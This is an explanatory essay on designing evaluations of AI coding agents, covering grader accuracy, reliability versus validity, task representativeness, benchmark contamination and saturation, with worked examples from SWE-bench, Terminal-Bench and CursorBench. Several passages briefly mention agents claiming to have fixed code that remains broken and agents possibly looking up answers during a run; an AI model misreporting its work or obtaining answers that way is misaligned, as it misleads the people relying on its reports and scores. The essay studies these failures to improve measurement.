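# Designing evaluations of AI coding agents: telling a meaningful score from a merely consistent one

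## What an evaluation of a coding agent measures, and how a steady score can mislead

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files and run commands, so that it can carry out a programming job from a written request. Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor are examples. To evaluate such an agent, someone gives it a set of programming tasks, applies a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded, and reports a score, usually the percentage of successes. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model. Other companies run their own evaluations to choose between agents or to find out whether agents use their products correctly.

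A coding agent's score can be badly wrong even if running the evaluation again gives nearly the same number. A fault that distorted the first score, such as a grader that accepts broken code, will distort the second in the same way.

### One run, from prompt to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a sample coding task to show the parts of an evaluation. The agent has to fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The task consists of a prompt describing the fault, a workspace (the folder of code the agent works in) and criteria for success, for example that the system rejects an empty password.

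A run is one attempt at the task. It begins when the evaluation software makes a fresh copy of the workspace and passes the prompt to the agent harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. The harness combines the prompt, its own standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with a tool call, such as one to open a file in the login code. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. This loop continues until the model replies without a tool call or the harness reaches a limit.

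The run produces a transcript (the full record of messages, tool calls and results) and a final state (the condition of the files and databases at the end). What the agent says in the transcript may not match the final state. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by telling a customer that a flight is booked, but the airline's database may hold no reservation. Similarly, a coding agent can say it has fixed a login system that still accepts empty passwords.

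A grader is whatever decides whether the run succeeded. For the login task, Anthropic lists automated tests that try an empty and a missing password, programs that scan the code for errors without running it, a check that the security log recorded the blocked attempt, and a check of the transcript for certain tool calls. It also lists an LLM judge, a language model that grades the quality of the code against written guidelines. Few real evaluations use all of these; according to Anthropic, they usually combine tests for correctness with an LLM judge for quality. The evaluator also has to choose whether a run must pass every grader or only reach a threshold on a weighted total, and the same run can succeed under one rule and fail under the other.

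The score is the share of successful runs across many tasks, and it measures the model and the harness together. Microsoft's *How to improve AI coding agent support* (2026) points out that the same model can behave differently in another harness, so a claim that one model beats another is "only half of the story".

### Public benchmarks and private comparisons

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can test an agent. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most widely used. Its tasks come from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an "issue". A programmer responds with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge the change if they accept it. Each issue paired with a merged change can serve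 as a task with a known solution.

To select usable tasks, Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each candidate, they installed the old code, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the human programmer's fix and ran the tests again. At least one test had to fail before the fix and pass after it, since otherwise the tests could not be used to distinguish repaired code from broken code. They also tried to drop tasks whose tests called a function by a name that only the fix had introduced, because nobody could guess the name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

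An agent receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code from before the human fix, which averages about 3,000 files. It does not see the tests. Grading software applies the agent's change to a clean copy of the code and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the change resolves the issue. The regression tests, which passed before and after the human fix, check that the agent has not broken anything else. A typical task has about 51 regression tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

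With this design, nobody has to read the agent's code, and a change that passes the tests counts even if it looks nothing like the human one. But the score then depends on the quality of the tests and the wording of the issue. OpenAI recruited software engineers to screen 1,699 of the tasks and in 2024 released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. It stopped reporting scores on that set in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but by July its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too.

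Companies often run private evaluations for a different purpose. For example, a company that sells a software development kit (SDK), a package of code that other programmers build on, may want to know whether the instructions it writes for agents help them use the SDK. Its customers now ask agents to write programs with the SDK, but the model inside the agent may have learned an outdated version or none at all. Microsoft's *How to measure AI agent extension effectiveness* (2026), by the developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz, describes the method. The company runs the same tasks with and without the instructions, keeping the model, harness, prompt and workspace the same. The runs without instructions are the baseline. The company then weighs the difference between the two scores against the extra cost. Instructions that improve results by 10% but triple the amount of text the model has to process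 may or may not be worth using.

The two kinds can mix. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks built from Meta's own merged code changes. The agent gets the title and summary of a change and starts from the code as it was just before that change. These changes had no recorded fail-to-pass tests, so an LLM judge compared the agent's work with the human version and scored it from 0 to 100.

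### A repeatable score and a meaningful one

Scores differ from one evaluation to the next for many reasons, and only some of the reasons matter to the person reading them. Signal is the variation that reflects what the evaluator wants to know. Noise is variation that has no bearing on the question but moves the score anyway. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use this split to define a measure of reliability that runs from 0 to 1:

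reliability = variance from signal / (variance from signal + variance from noise)

A benchmark's reliability depends on the question being asked, because the question determines how much of the variance, or spread, in scores counts as signal. For example, some models do unusually well in one particular harness. That variation is signal for a company choosing a complete agent to deploy, but noise for a researcher ranking the models themselves. Across the 22 benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete agents, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models on the same data.

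Reliability is how closely a measurement repeats when nothing relevant has changed, and validity is how well it reflects what it is meant to measure. The distinction comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of validity and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only a small share of those benchmarks concerned code, and the review stops at 2024, so the figures describe general practice in evaluating language models up to then.

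A score can be consistent without being meaningful, as an invented example shows. A company has 100 tasks, each asking an agent to build a small application with the company's SDK. The grader only searches the agent's output for the SDK's name. Five runs of the whole set score 97, 98, 97, 97 and 98, but only 40 of the 100 applications build and work. The company then rewrites its instructions for agents, and the number of working applications rises to 70. Five more runs with the same grader score 98, 97, 98, 97 and 97, so the average is 97.4 both times. A team that looked only at this score would wrongly conclude that the rewrite had achieved nothing.

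The name check is highly reliable but nearly useless for answering the question, because it passes incorrect work (a false acceptance) and repeats this error every time. Microsoft warns of the same problem: a comment reading "TODO: Add Contoso Identity integration" would satisfy a search for the product's name even though the agent has integrated nothing. It also reports evaluations in which checks of the code's text passed more than 90% of the time on projects that did not compile. It gives no counts for those evaluations, but better-documented cases exist.

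In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and compared how often they submitted a change with how often the change passed the tests. GPT-5 submitted a change in 100% of its runs and resolved 44%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted one in 70% and resolved 50%, so ranking the two by submissions would have favored the weaker model. Across the four models, the five runs on most tasks either all succeeded or all failed, so running such a task again mostly repeats the first result. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a change all five times and failed all five times, though some of these failures may be due to tests that reject correct fixes.

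Shahidi and colleagues deliberately broke a grader by having it read only the agent's own account of its work and never the code. It passed 90% to 96% of the work of four models, while the proper grader passed 64% to 73%. The broken grader's average scores still put the models in the expected order. A measurement can be useless for estimating how often an agent succeeds but retain some value for judging which agent is better, so its validity, like its reliability, depends on the claim it is used to support.

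### Where the points in a score come from

It helps to write the observed score as a sum:

observed score = true success rate + task shift + grading shift + environment shift + chance

The true success rate is how often the agent would succeed at the work the evaluator cares about. The task shift arises when the test tasks are easier or harder than that work. The grading shift is the net effect of accepting incorrect work, which raises the score, and rejecting correct work, which lowers it. The environment shift arises when the test conditions differ from those of real use, as when a company whose customers use Windows tests its agent on Linux. Each shift is a systematic error, meaning it moves the score in the same direction every time the evaluation runs. The rest of the difference between the score and the true success rate is due to chance, mainly because a model given the same prompt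 twice may write different code.

In the invented case, suppose the tasks and the environment are faultless, so that all the error lies in the grading.

| | Working applications | Grading shift | Average score from the name check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 40 | +57.4 | 97.4 |
| After the rewrite | 70 | +27.4 | 97.4 |

Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error from chance, whose typical size falls with the square root of the number of runs. A score that alternates between 97 and 98 has a typical error from chance of about half a point. Five runs cut that to about 0.2 and a hundred runs to 0.05, but the 57.4 points do not change. Repetition is still useful. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that a single-run score on SWE-bench Verified could move by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. But repetition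 reduces only the error from chance, and a very narrow margin of error makes a distorted score look more reliable than it is.

Comparing two scores cancels a shift in them only if the shift is the same size in both conditions. Sometimes it does cancel. In a further test by Shahidi and colleagues, an LLM judge from a different model family scored the agents about 11.5 points higher than the original judge and ranked them identically. In the table above, though, the shift shrinks by 30 points as the true rate rises by 30, so the measured score doesn't change at all. The evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether a shift is constant, so someone has to build and run a sample of the applications to find out.

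A benchmark score depends partly on which tasks happened to be chosen, and a different selection would give a somewhat different score. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Accuracy on the larger population is always less certain, and rerunning the same tasks does not reduce that uncertainty, but adding tasks does. In the tests by Shahidi and colleagues, the task accounted for 65% to 73% of the variation in scores and the grader for 11% to 24%. Repetition accounted for almost none, although up to one in six verdicts changed between identical runs.

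More tasks have a limit too. For ranking models, Hardy and colleagues expand the reliability formula to

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

where M is the variance between models, T the variance that arises because models differ in which tasks suit them, H the same for harnesses, R everything left over, t the number of tasks and h the number of harnesses. As t grows, the terms containing it vanish, but H/h remains. If H were as large as M and the benchmark used two harnesses, reliability could never exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, with any number of tasks. On the leaderboard data they studied, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097.

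There is some disagreement about how errors from different sources combine. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, multiplies them. If an evaluation's choice of tasks preserves 70% of the valid signal, its simulation of users 80% and its grading 75%, then 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 leaves 42%. In the sum given above, errors can instead offset each other. If tasks that are too easy add ten points and tests that are too strict remove ten, the score is right by accident. Caban presents the multiplication as a heuristic, and could not put a number on the grading factor for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined. The sum is easier to use, since an evaluator can estimate each shift by fixing one source of error and scoring again. Under either method, agreement between graders does not establish accuracy, because judges who share a misconception can agree perfectly.

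### Six requirements from practice

Mastykarz turned these concerns into a list in July 2026, in Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026). AX stands for "agent experience", the practice of making coding agents work correctly with a company's technology. A sound evaluation, on this account, needs:

1. representative prompts, which a developer might plausibly type and which contain no grading information;
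2. accurate criteria, capable of deciding whether the output does the task correctly, including whether the code works;
3. unambiguous criteria, which give the same verdict on the same output every time;
4. multiple runs, at least five for each task;
5. a clean environment, free of user names, folder names and other hints that could steer the agent;
6. a representative environment, matching the systems that most users have.

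The list covers every error term in the sum. Representative prompts limit the task shift, accurate criteria limit the grading shift, and the two requirements for the environment limit the environment shift. Unambiguous criteria limit the effect of chance on the grader's verdicts, and multiple runs limit its effect on the measurement of the agent's work.

Mastykarz draws on experience building an evaluation platform at Microsoft and supports the list mostly with reasons and anecdotes, so it is best read as one practitioner's view. Its boldest claim is that leaving out any one of the six requirements produces scores that "look right but mean nothing". The name check fits this claim, because it is unambiguous and could meet five of the requirements, but its inaccurate criterion is enough to make its score meaningless. As a general rule the claim looks too strong, because the grader that never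 read the code still ranked four models correctly. The list also omits contamination, the presence of tasks or solutions in a model's training data. This matters less for a company's unpublished tasks than for a benchmark like SWE-bench, whose answers have been on GitHub from the start.

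## Whether the tasks represent the work in question

A set of tasks represents a body of work, called the population, when an agent succeeds on the tasks about as often as it would on that work. The difference between the two success rates is the task shift from the previous section. The evaluator has to name the population, because the same 500 tasks can represent one population well and another badly. The population might be the bug reports that customers filed against a billing system last year, or the first programs that newcomers write with a company's SDK.

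Part of that shift comes from proportions. Suppose the work falls into several kinds, and the agent succeeds on kind k with probability p(k). If kind k makes up a share v(k) of the evaluation and a share w(k) of the population, then

shift from proportions = sum over all kinds of (v(k) − w(k)) × p(k)

An evaluator who knows the shares can correct this by weighting the results. The rest of the shift comes from differences within a kind, for example when the bug reports in the evaluation are clearer than the ones developers usually get. Weighting cannot correct for that, because the evaluation does not include the unclear reports.

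A benchmark's mix of tasks can differ widely from the mix in real work, as it does in SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that 87% of its tasks are bug fixes and 9% are feature requests. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. The people who screened the tasks estimated that engineers familiar with the code would need less than an hour for about 90% of them. Brand and Denain attribute much of this to how the tasks were selected. The benchmark uses merged changes that also alter the project's tests, which tend to be small, isolated repairs, and the human screeners then removed issues that were hard to understand.

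*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. The most common specific request, at 18.2% of prompts, was to explain existing code or behavior. Operations in git, the system that records versions of code, made up 12.6%, and writing new code and debugging made up 12.1% each. In a quarter of the sessions, the human wrote all the code that was finally saved. A benchmark of bug fixes doesn't test explanation and tests only a little writing of new code. But the developers in SWE-chat were early adopters who agreed to have their sessions logged, and most of them used Claude Code, so a bank that wants to know what its own developers ask for would have to sample their requests.

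Representativeness is easily confused with difficulty. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs done by typing commands, includes puzzles such as finding the best move in a chess position. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* gives this puzzle as an example of work that developers rarely hand to an agent. Even if such a task is very hard, an agent's result on it may reveal little about how well the agent would do a team's daily work. If most of that work is easy, a representative set of tasks will be mostly easy too.

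Representativeness is also easily confused with surface realism, which is how much a single task looks like real work. Every SWE-bench task is realistic because it is a real issue from a real project, but the collection is mostly small repairs to a few well-known Python projects. Some features that make a task look realistic have almost no effect on the score.

### Benchmark issues rewritten as developers' requests

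In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared developers' requests with the issue texts in benchmarks. They took the first request from each SWE-chat session, dropped small talk and pasted machine output, and kept 718 requests. The benchmark sample was 1,229 issue texts from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. A language model sorted the contents of each text into categories. For a bug, these were the problem, the desired behavior, the steps to reproduce the fault, environment details, and other content such as links and dates.

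The developers' requests contained only a problem statement, or a problem statement and something from the remainder, in 88% of cases, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. In tone, 87% of the requests were casual, while 94% of the issues were formal.

Kim and colleagues then took 381 issues that contained every category and produced several versions of each, leaving out chosen categories and rephrasing the text in a casual style. The code and the hidden tests stayed the same across versions, so only the request or chance could change the score. Seven models attempted the original issues and a realistic mix of short versions, three times each in the same harness. Four of the models also attempted versions that differed in one respect at a time.

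| Change to the request | Models | Average change in success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic mix, all tasks | 7 | −6.4 |
| Realistic mix, bug fixes only | 7 | −9.1 |
| Realistic mix, feature requests only | 7 | −3.7 |
| Casual style only, bug fixes | 4 | 0.0 |
| Casual style only, feature requests | 4 | −1.8 |
| Reproduction steps, environment and remainder removed, bug fixes | 4 | −1.8 |
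| Desired behavior then removed as well, bug fixes | 4 | −8.0 |
| Motivation removed, feature requests | 4 | −3.4 |

None of the style changes had a statistically significant effect for any model, but removing the description of the desired behavior had a significant effect for all four. So an evaluator can make formal issues more realistic by rewriting them in a chatty voice and still measure nearly the same thing, but leaving out even one sentence about what the program should do changes what the evaluation measures.

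Length is a poor guide for the same reason. The realistic versions averaged 1,417 characters, close to the 1,427 of real requests and well below the 1,672 to 2,776 of the usual benchmarks. But the score depends more on what a request contains than on how long it is. For bug fixes, agents scored 3.8 to 6.1 points higher when the problem statement came with the desired behavior than when it came with miscellaneous extras. Several companies now advertise short prompts. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, for example, reports task descriptions a third as long as those of SWE-Bench Pro. Whether the shorter descriptions make the tasks more representative depends on what information they leave out.

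Two features of the design suggest that the loss in practice is smaller than 6.4 points. First, the hidden tests still check everything in the original issue, including behavior that the short request no longer mentions. An agent may therefore fail them by making a sensible choice that a developer would accept, and the design cannot distinguish this from a real failure to understand the request. Second, a developer can answer a question or correct a first attempt, which the single-turn setup rules out. Kim and colleagues also tested none of the leading models of the time, which may be better at guessing what a terse request means.

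### From a leaderboard to a choice of agent

Each step is questionable in the common argument that agent A beats agent B on a public benchmark, the benchmark's tasks resemble our work, and so A is better for us. These problems are separate from whether A's lead is larger than chance would produce.

"A" on the leaderboard may not be the agent that the company would use. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that coding benchmarks are misaligned with the way people now build software with agents. Their main evidence is Terminal-Bench results for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 58.0% of the tasks in the Claude Code harness and 79.8% in the ForgeCode harness. That difference is as large as the gap between some generations of models. A company that chooses Opus 4.6 for its 79.8% score and then deploys it in another harness is using a different agent from the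 one that was tested.

Gorinova and colleagues, who work at the software company Tessl, also criticize benchmarks for grading against tests derived from one reference solution, which penalizes other valid designs. They add that a team cannot tell from a single end-to-end score which part of its system failed. They want submissions to list the model, harness version, environment and dataset version, and to include at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes.

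They also answer three objections. The first is that end-to-end scores reflect real usage. They agree, and ask only that these scores not be reported alone or treated as a property of the model. I think the objection is mostly right for a buyer who will use exactly the tested combination, since the combined score is the one that matters to that buyer. The second is that testing parts separately costs too much. They reply that choosing systems on misleading scores costs more, which is plausible, but they give no figures. The third is that a reference solution is a reasonable standard. They accept this only for tasks specified so tightly that no other solution would be reasonable.

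That last concession bears on the claim that the tasks resemble the company's work. SWE-bench tasks have a clear issue and a cleanly merged fix because the selection required both. Developers also ask agents to design an interface, upgrade a dependency or choose between two architectures. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) adds that tasks in a company come with internal libraries, team conventions, files of standing instructions, and a dozen extensions that compete for the model's attention.

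Internal libraries may matter most, because they are absent from the model's training data. According to Microsoft's *When the model has never seen your code* (2026), a model rarely flags that a library is unfamiliar and instead writes code patterned on the closest public one it knows. If an internal login library relies on certificates, for example, the agent may configure it as though it used OAuth, a common public standard, and the result will look plausible. Microsoft uses constructed examples and gives no rates, so how often this happens is an open question. Still, an agent's skill with Django is weak evidence of its skill with a private framework that only looks like Django.

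Suppose, though, that both premises hold, at least roughly. The conclusion still needs the two agents to keep their order when the mix of work changes. Here is an invented case in which they do not:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on bug fixes | 80% | 74% |
| Success on new features | 40% | 60% |
| Benchmark score (87% bug fixes, 13% features) | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Company's own work (30% bug fixes, 70% features) | 52.0% | 64.2% |

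Even if every benchmark task here exactly matched something the company does, Agent A would still win on the benchmark and lose by 12 points on the company's actual work.

It is less clear how often real rankings flip like this. When Kim and colleagues switched to realistic requests, the only change in their ranking of seven models was that MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, passing two models that had led it by a point or less. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points against one of these, Qwen3.7 Plus, but their own averages imply a shift of 1.5. The models that changed places were nearly equal to begin with, and the underlying tasks stayed the same, so this is a mild test.

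Whether a model is "better for us" also depends on price. On Cursor's own leaderboard, CursorBench 4.1, Gemini 4 Neon's second-highest listed score is 63.7%, at $6.54 a task, while Fable 5.2 at maximum effort scores 61.3% and costs $48.11 a task.

Microsoft recommends benchmarks for weeding out clearly incapable models. This is better supported than the same article's claim that a benchmark carries no information about a use case it did not test, which is too strong and would make the weeding out pointless. A large gap on a public benchmark probably carries over to other work, though a small one may not. For the agents that remain, Microsoft advises a company to start with five to ten of its own most common tasks, which can expose a large difference but are too few to settle a small one.

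### Naming the library, and starting from an empty folder

A company writing its own tasks has to decide how much to reveal in the prompt. Microsoft distinguishes between prompts that name the library, such as "add login with Contoso Identity", and prompts that request login without naming it. The first kind tests whether the agent can use the library, and the second tests whether the agent will choose it.

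Mixing the two hides the cause of a bad result. With an open prompt, the agent must choose the library and then use it correctly, so

share of runs with correct use = chance of choosing it × chance of correct use once chosen

An agent that chooses the library 30% of the time and then uses it correctly 90% of the time scores 27%, the same as an agent that chooses it 90% of the time and uses it correctly 30% of the time. In the first case the company has to make its library easier to find, and in the second it has to explain it better. Prompts that name the library isolate how often the agent uses it correctly, but only approximately, because an agent left to itself may pick the library mainly for jobs that suit it and do better on those than when a prompt imposes it.

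The two kinds of prompt also serve different people. A developer who asked for a login page and got a working one built with a competitor's library has no reason to complain. Only the vendor counts that run as a failure, and the vendor should not report it as evidence that the agent writes bad code.

Evaluators face a similar choice about the workspace. In an empty folder the agent builds from scratch, while in an existing codebase it has to fit its work to what is there. Microsoft illustrates the difference with an extension (an add-on such as an instruction file) that improves results by 20% on from-scratch tasks and by 8% on integration tasks. A single average of 14% describes neither kind of task, and it assumes equal numbers of both. If four fifths of customers' work takes place in existing code, the average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.4%.

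An existing codebase can make a task easier or harder. Microsoft points out that agents imitate the code around them, so they learn to use an internal library from good examples in the workspace, and pick up outdated calls if it is full of them. But new code also has to work with what is already there, and can break it. Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty in *EvoWeb* by giving 14 models ten successive requests for each of 32 web applications. After each follow-up request, a browser agent ran five tests: three of the new feature, one of whether it worked with an earlier feature, and one repeated from an earlier round. Models consistently scored lower on making features work together than on the new features, and did worse on later requests that depended on more of the earlier ones.

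The agents in EvoWeb were extending their own code, which is somewhat different from working on a codebase that other people have built over ten years. EvoWeb is still good evidence that from-scratch scores can't substitute for integration scores, and that a company should report the two separately.

### Tasks whose answers the model has seen

A task doesn't represent new work if its answer was in the model's training data, even if the task matches the population in every other way. This is called contamination, and public benchmarks are highly vulnerable to it because AI companies train their models on public code.

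OpenAI tested SWE-bench Verified for contamination in February 2026. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks. GPT-5 was given each task's identifier, description, human-written fix and tests, and could vary its approach over up to 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information the answer contained beyond what the question had supplied. For cases rated as strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

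All three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini, given only an identifier, returned details of a Django issue about usernames, the corrected pattern and the line numbers. Claude quoted a comment in the code word for word. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so the probe establishes that contamination exists across companies, but not how many of the 500 tasks it affects. Recall under persistent questioning also doesn't prove that a model draws on the same memory in an ordinary run.

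There is other evidence for that. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, from Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentions that this parameter may have arrived around Django 4.1 or 4.2, so the model was using information about the project's later history. On a set of 500 tasks, 31 successes add 6.2 percentage points to the score. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 solutions may have been lucky or skillful guesses, but the comparison shows that memory could explain much of the recent progress.

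The `edit_only` case also shows that memory raises scores most on tasks the agent would otherwise be likely to fail. Let p be the chance that an agent passes a task without remembering anything, and r the chance that it remembers enough to pass regardless. Its success rate is then p + r × (1 − p), so memory adds r × (1 − p). If r is one half, memory adds 5 points on a clearly described task where p is 90%. On a task whose tests require an unstated name, p might be 2%, and memory would add 49 points.

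Faulty tests and contamination therefore reinforce each other. Once the strongest agents solve nearly all the fair tasks, their ranking depends on the unfair ones, which favor whichever model saw more of the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an individual's audit posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated that 15% to 24% of that benchmark's tasks are unsolvable and likewise observed that some tests reward guessing what the maintainers intended or having memorized their code.

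Other ways of detecting contamination also have limits. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models could name the file to be changed up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks, against up to 53% on tasks from elsewhere. The 53% shows how often a model can guess a path from ordinary naming habits. Only the excess points to memory, and familiarity with the project could explain some of that. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful changes with the human ones and found too little overlap to suggest copying. This comparison would catch an agent that reproduces a whole fix but miss one that remembers a single parameter name and writes the rest itself.

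Comparing scores on old and new tasks does not isolate the effect of memorization because, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, the comparison changes the tasks as well as their age. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), for example, an agent that solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified solved at most 19.25% of a set built from recent issues, a gap of about 24 points. A comparison within the new set is more informative. The best agent there solved 22.96% of tasks from the projects that SWE-bench uses and 18.89% from other projects, although the others were generally simpler. Because the fixes were recent in both groups, this much smaller gap of about four points looks more like familiarity with the projects than memory of particular answers.

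### What secrecy costs

To ensure that no model has seen the tasks, evaluators can keep collecting issues that postdate a model's training, write new tasks, or keep the tasks private. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes DeepSWE, a set of 113 original tasks whose solutions never entered the projects' public code. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses 100 expert-written tasks, 76 of which are private, and its makers checked them for similarity to 93 public datasets.

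Even when newly written tasks are kept secret, they represent only what the experts who invented them consider typical or interesting, whereas tasks taken from a project's history are at least a sample of work that happened. CursorBench avoids this problem by drawing on real sessions. Jain describes how Cursor, which sells a coding agent, traces saved code back to the request that produced it, so that each request comes with a known solution, and replaces the tasks every few months. The tasks come mainly from the work of Cursor's own engineers, so it is also clear what population they represent.

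Jain reports that CursorBench separates leading models better than public benchmarks do and matches measurements of live use more closely. These claims may well be right, but outsiders cannot check them because Cursor holds the tasks, the grader and the live data. Even Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, takes its CursorBench figures from Cursor's leaderboard. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes the general problem as a transfer of authority to the curator, who alone controls access, updates and scoring. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that closed benchmarks do not stop companies from testing privately and publishing only the favorable results.

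The recent history of SWE-Bench Pro shows the value of letting outsiders read a benchmark's tasks. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 but withdrew its recommendation in July, after reviewers read the public tasks and their tests and found many of them faulty. The LessWrong audit independently reached a similar result. If all the tasks had been secret, both audits would have needed the owner's permission, and the faults might have continued to affect the scores. OpenAI responded by asking for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation. In February it had also called for benchmarks to be written privately.

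*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes keeping the live tasks secret but publishing how the curator chooses them, who evaluates, and how they test for contamination. The curator would also be independent of the companies under test. This would answer many of the complaints about CursorBench, but it would not have revealed the `edit_only` problem, because nobody can find an unstated requirement without comparing the issue with the test. So a private benchmark also needs an outside auditor who can see the tasks.

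Keeping a test set private does not fully prevent contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds and finds that a private test set addresses one of them. An agent with internet access, for instance, may still look up an answer during the run. New tasks, like old ones, can also have weak tests.

The people who write the tasks for a company's internal evaluation also rely on its score, so they lose little by keeping the tasks private, as long as a colleague who did not write them reads them critically. A secret benchmark owned by an interested party is weak evidence for a public claim that one agent is better than another, and a public benchmark that is several years old may be even weaker. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recommends fixed benchmarks for comparing methods under stable conditions and regularly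 renewed ones for judging the newest models.

### Tasks that every agent solves

Benchmarks also become less useful as agents improve. A task is saturated when every agent under comparison always solves it, so it adds the same amount to every score and cannot help distinguish the agents. If a share s of the tasks is saturated and two agents differ by d points on the rest, their overall scores differ by only (1 − s) × d. With 80% of tasks saturated, a 10-point difference on the rest shrinks to 2 points overall, which chance can easily hide.

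Benchmarks can saturate quickly. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the success rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The remaining room for improvement was smaller than it seemed, because no agent could fairly pass some of the broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, and leading systems now solve almost all of those that remain. It uses a harder subset to compare those systems and keeps the full set for weaker ones. Saturation, like representativeness, is relative, so a task that is useless for comparing the best agents can still be informative about cheaper models.

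For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench counts a task as saturated when every class of model, small or large, in the latest generation of every family solves it in five out of five attempts. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will pass all five attempts with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If six such models were tested independently, the chance that all six would pass is about 4%. The rule will therefore seldom discard a task that several models still fail occasionally, though it may keep a few that are no longer useful.

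Only two tasks met it. Terminal-Bench removed six others: two because models refused to attempt them, two because their solutions had become public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. It repaired 19 more.

Saturated tasks are still part of the work an agent would do, so removing them lowers the score even though no agent has become worse. An evaluator who wants to estimate how often an agent succeeds at a population of work should therefore keep them in their true proportion. If the aim is to rank strong agents, the evaluator can drop them, along with tasks that every agent fails, but should then stop reading the score as a share of real work. A company can also run its saturated tasks separately after each update, since a sudden failure on them would be informative.

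Either way, scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. Terminal-Bench marks this in its version numbers. A change in the first number, such as from 3.0 to 4.0, means the tasks or the agents' working conditions have changed and everyone must rerun the benchmark. A change in the second means only the grading has changed, so evaluators can regrade the old runs. A change in the third leaves existing results valid.

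## Whether passing means the work was done

Even a representative set of tasks gives a wrong score if the grading criterion fails correct work or passes incorrect work. The false rejection rate, r, is the share of correct work that fails, and the false acceptance rate, a, is the share of incorrect work that passes. Depending on the evaluator's purpose, "correct" might mean that the program does what the prompt asked or that the project's maintainers would merge the change. A criterion can be accurate for one of these purposes and inaccurate for the other.

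Let p be the true success rate. A share p of the runs are correct, and the grader passes 1 − r of those. The other 1 − p are incorrect, and the grader passes a of those. Adding the two groups gives

observed pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Subtracting p from the score leaves the grading shift, (1 − p)a − pr. The score can also be written as a + (1 − r − a)p. An agent that never succeeds scores a, a perfect agent scores 1 − r, and each point of improvement in the true success rate adds 1 − r − a points to the score. Suppose a grader rejects 20% of correct work and accepts 10% of incorrect work. When the true success rate rises by ten points, from 60% to 70%, the score rises by only seven, from 52% to 59%. In the earlier example of searching for an SDK's name, a was close to 1, so almost none of the improvement appeared in the score.

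If r and a are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, they shrink the differences between agents but keep the order. The order can change when the rates differ:

| | True success rate | False rejection | False acceptance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 25% | 5% | 54% |
| Agent B | 65% | 10% | 5% | 60% |

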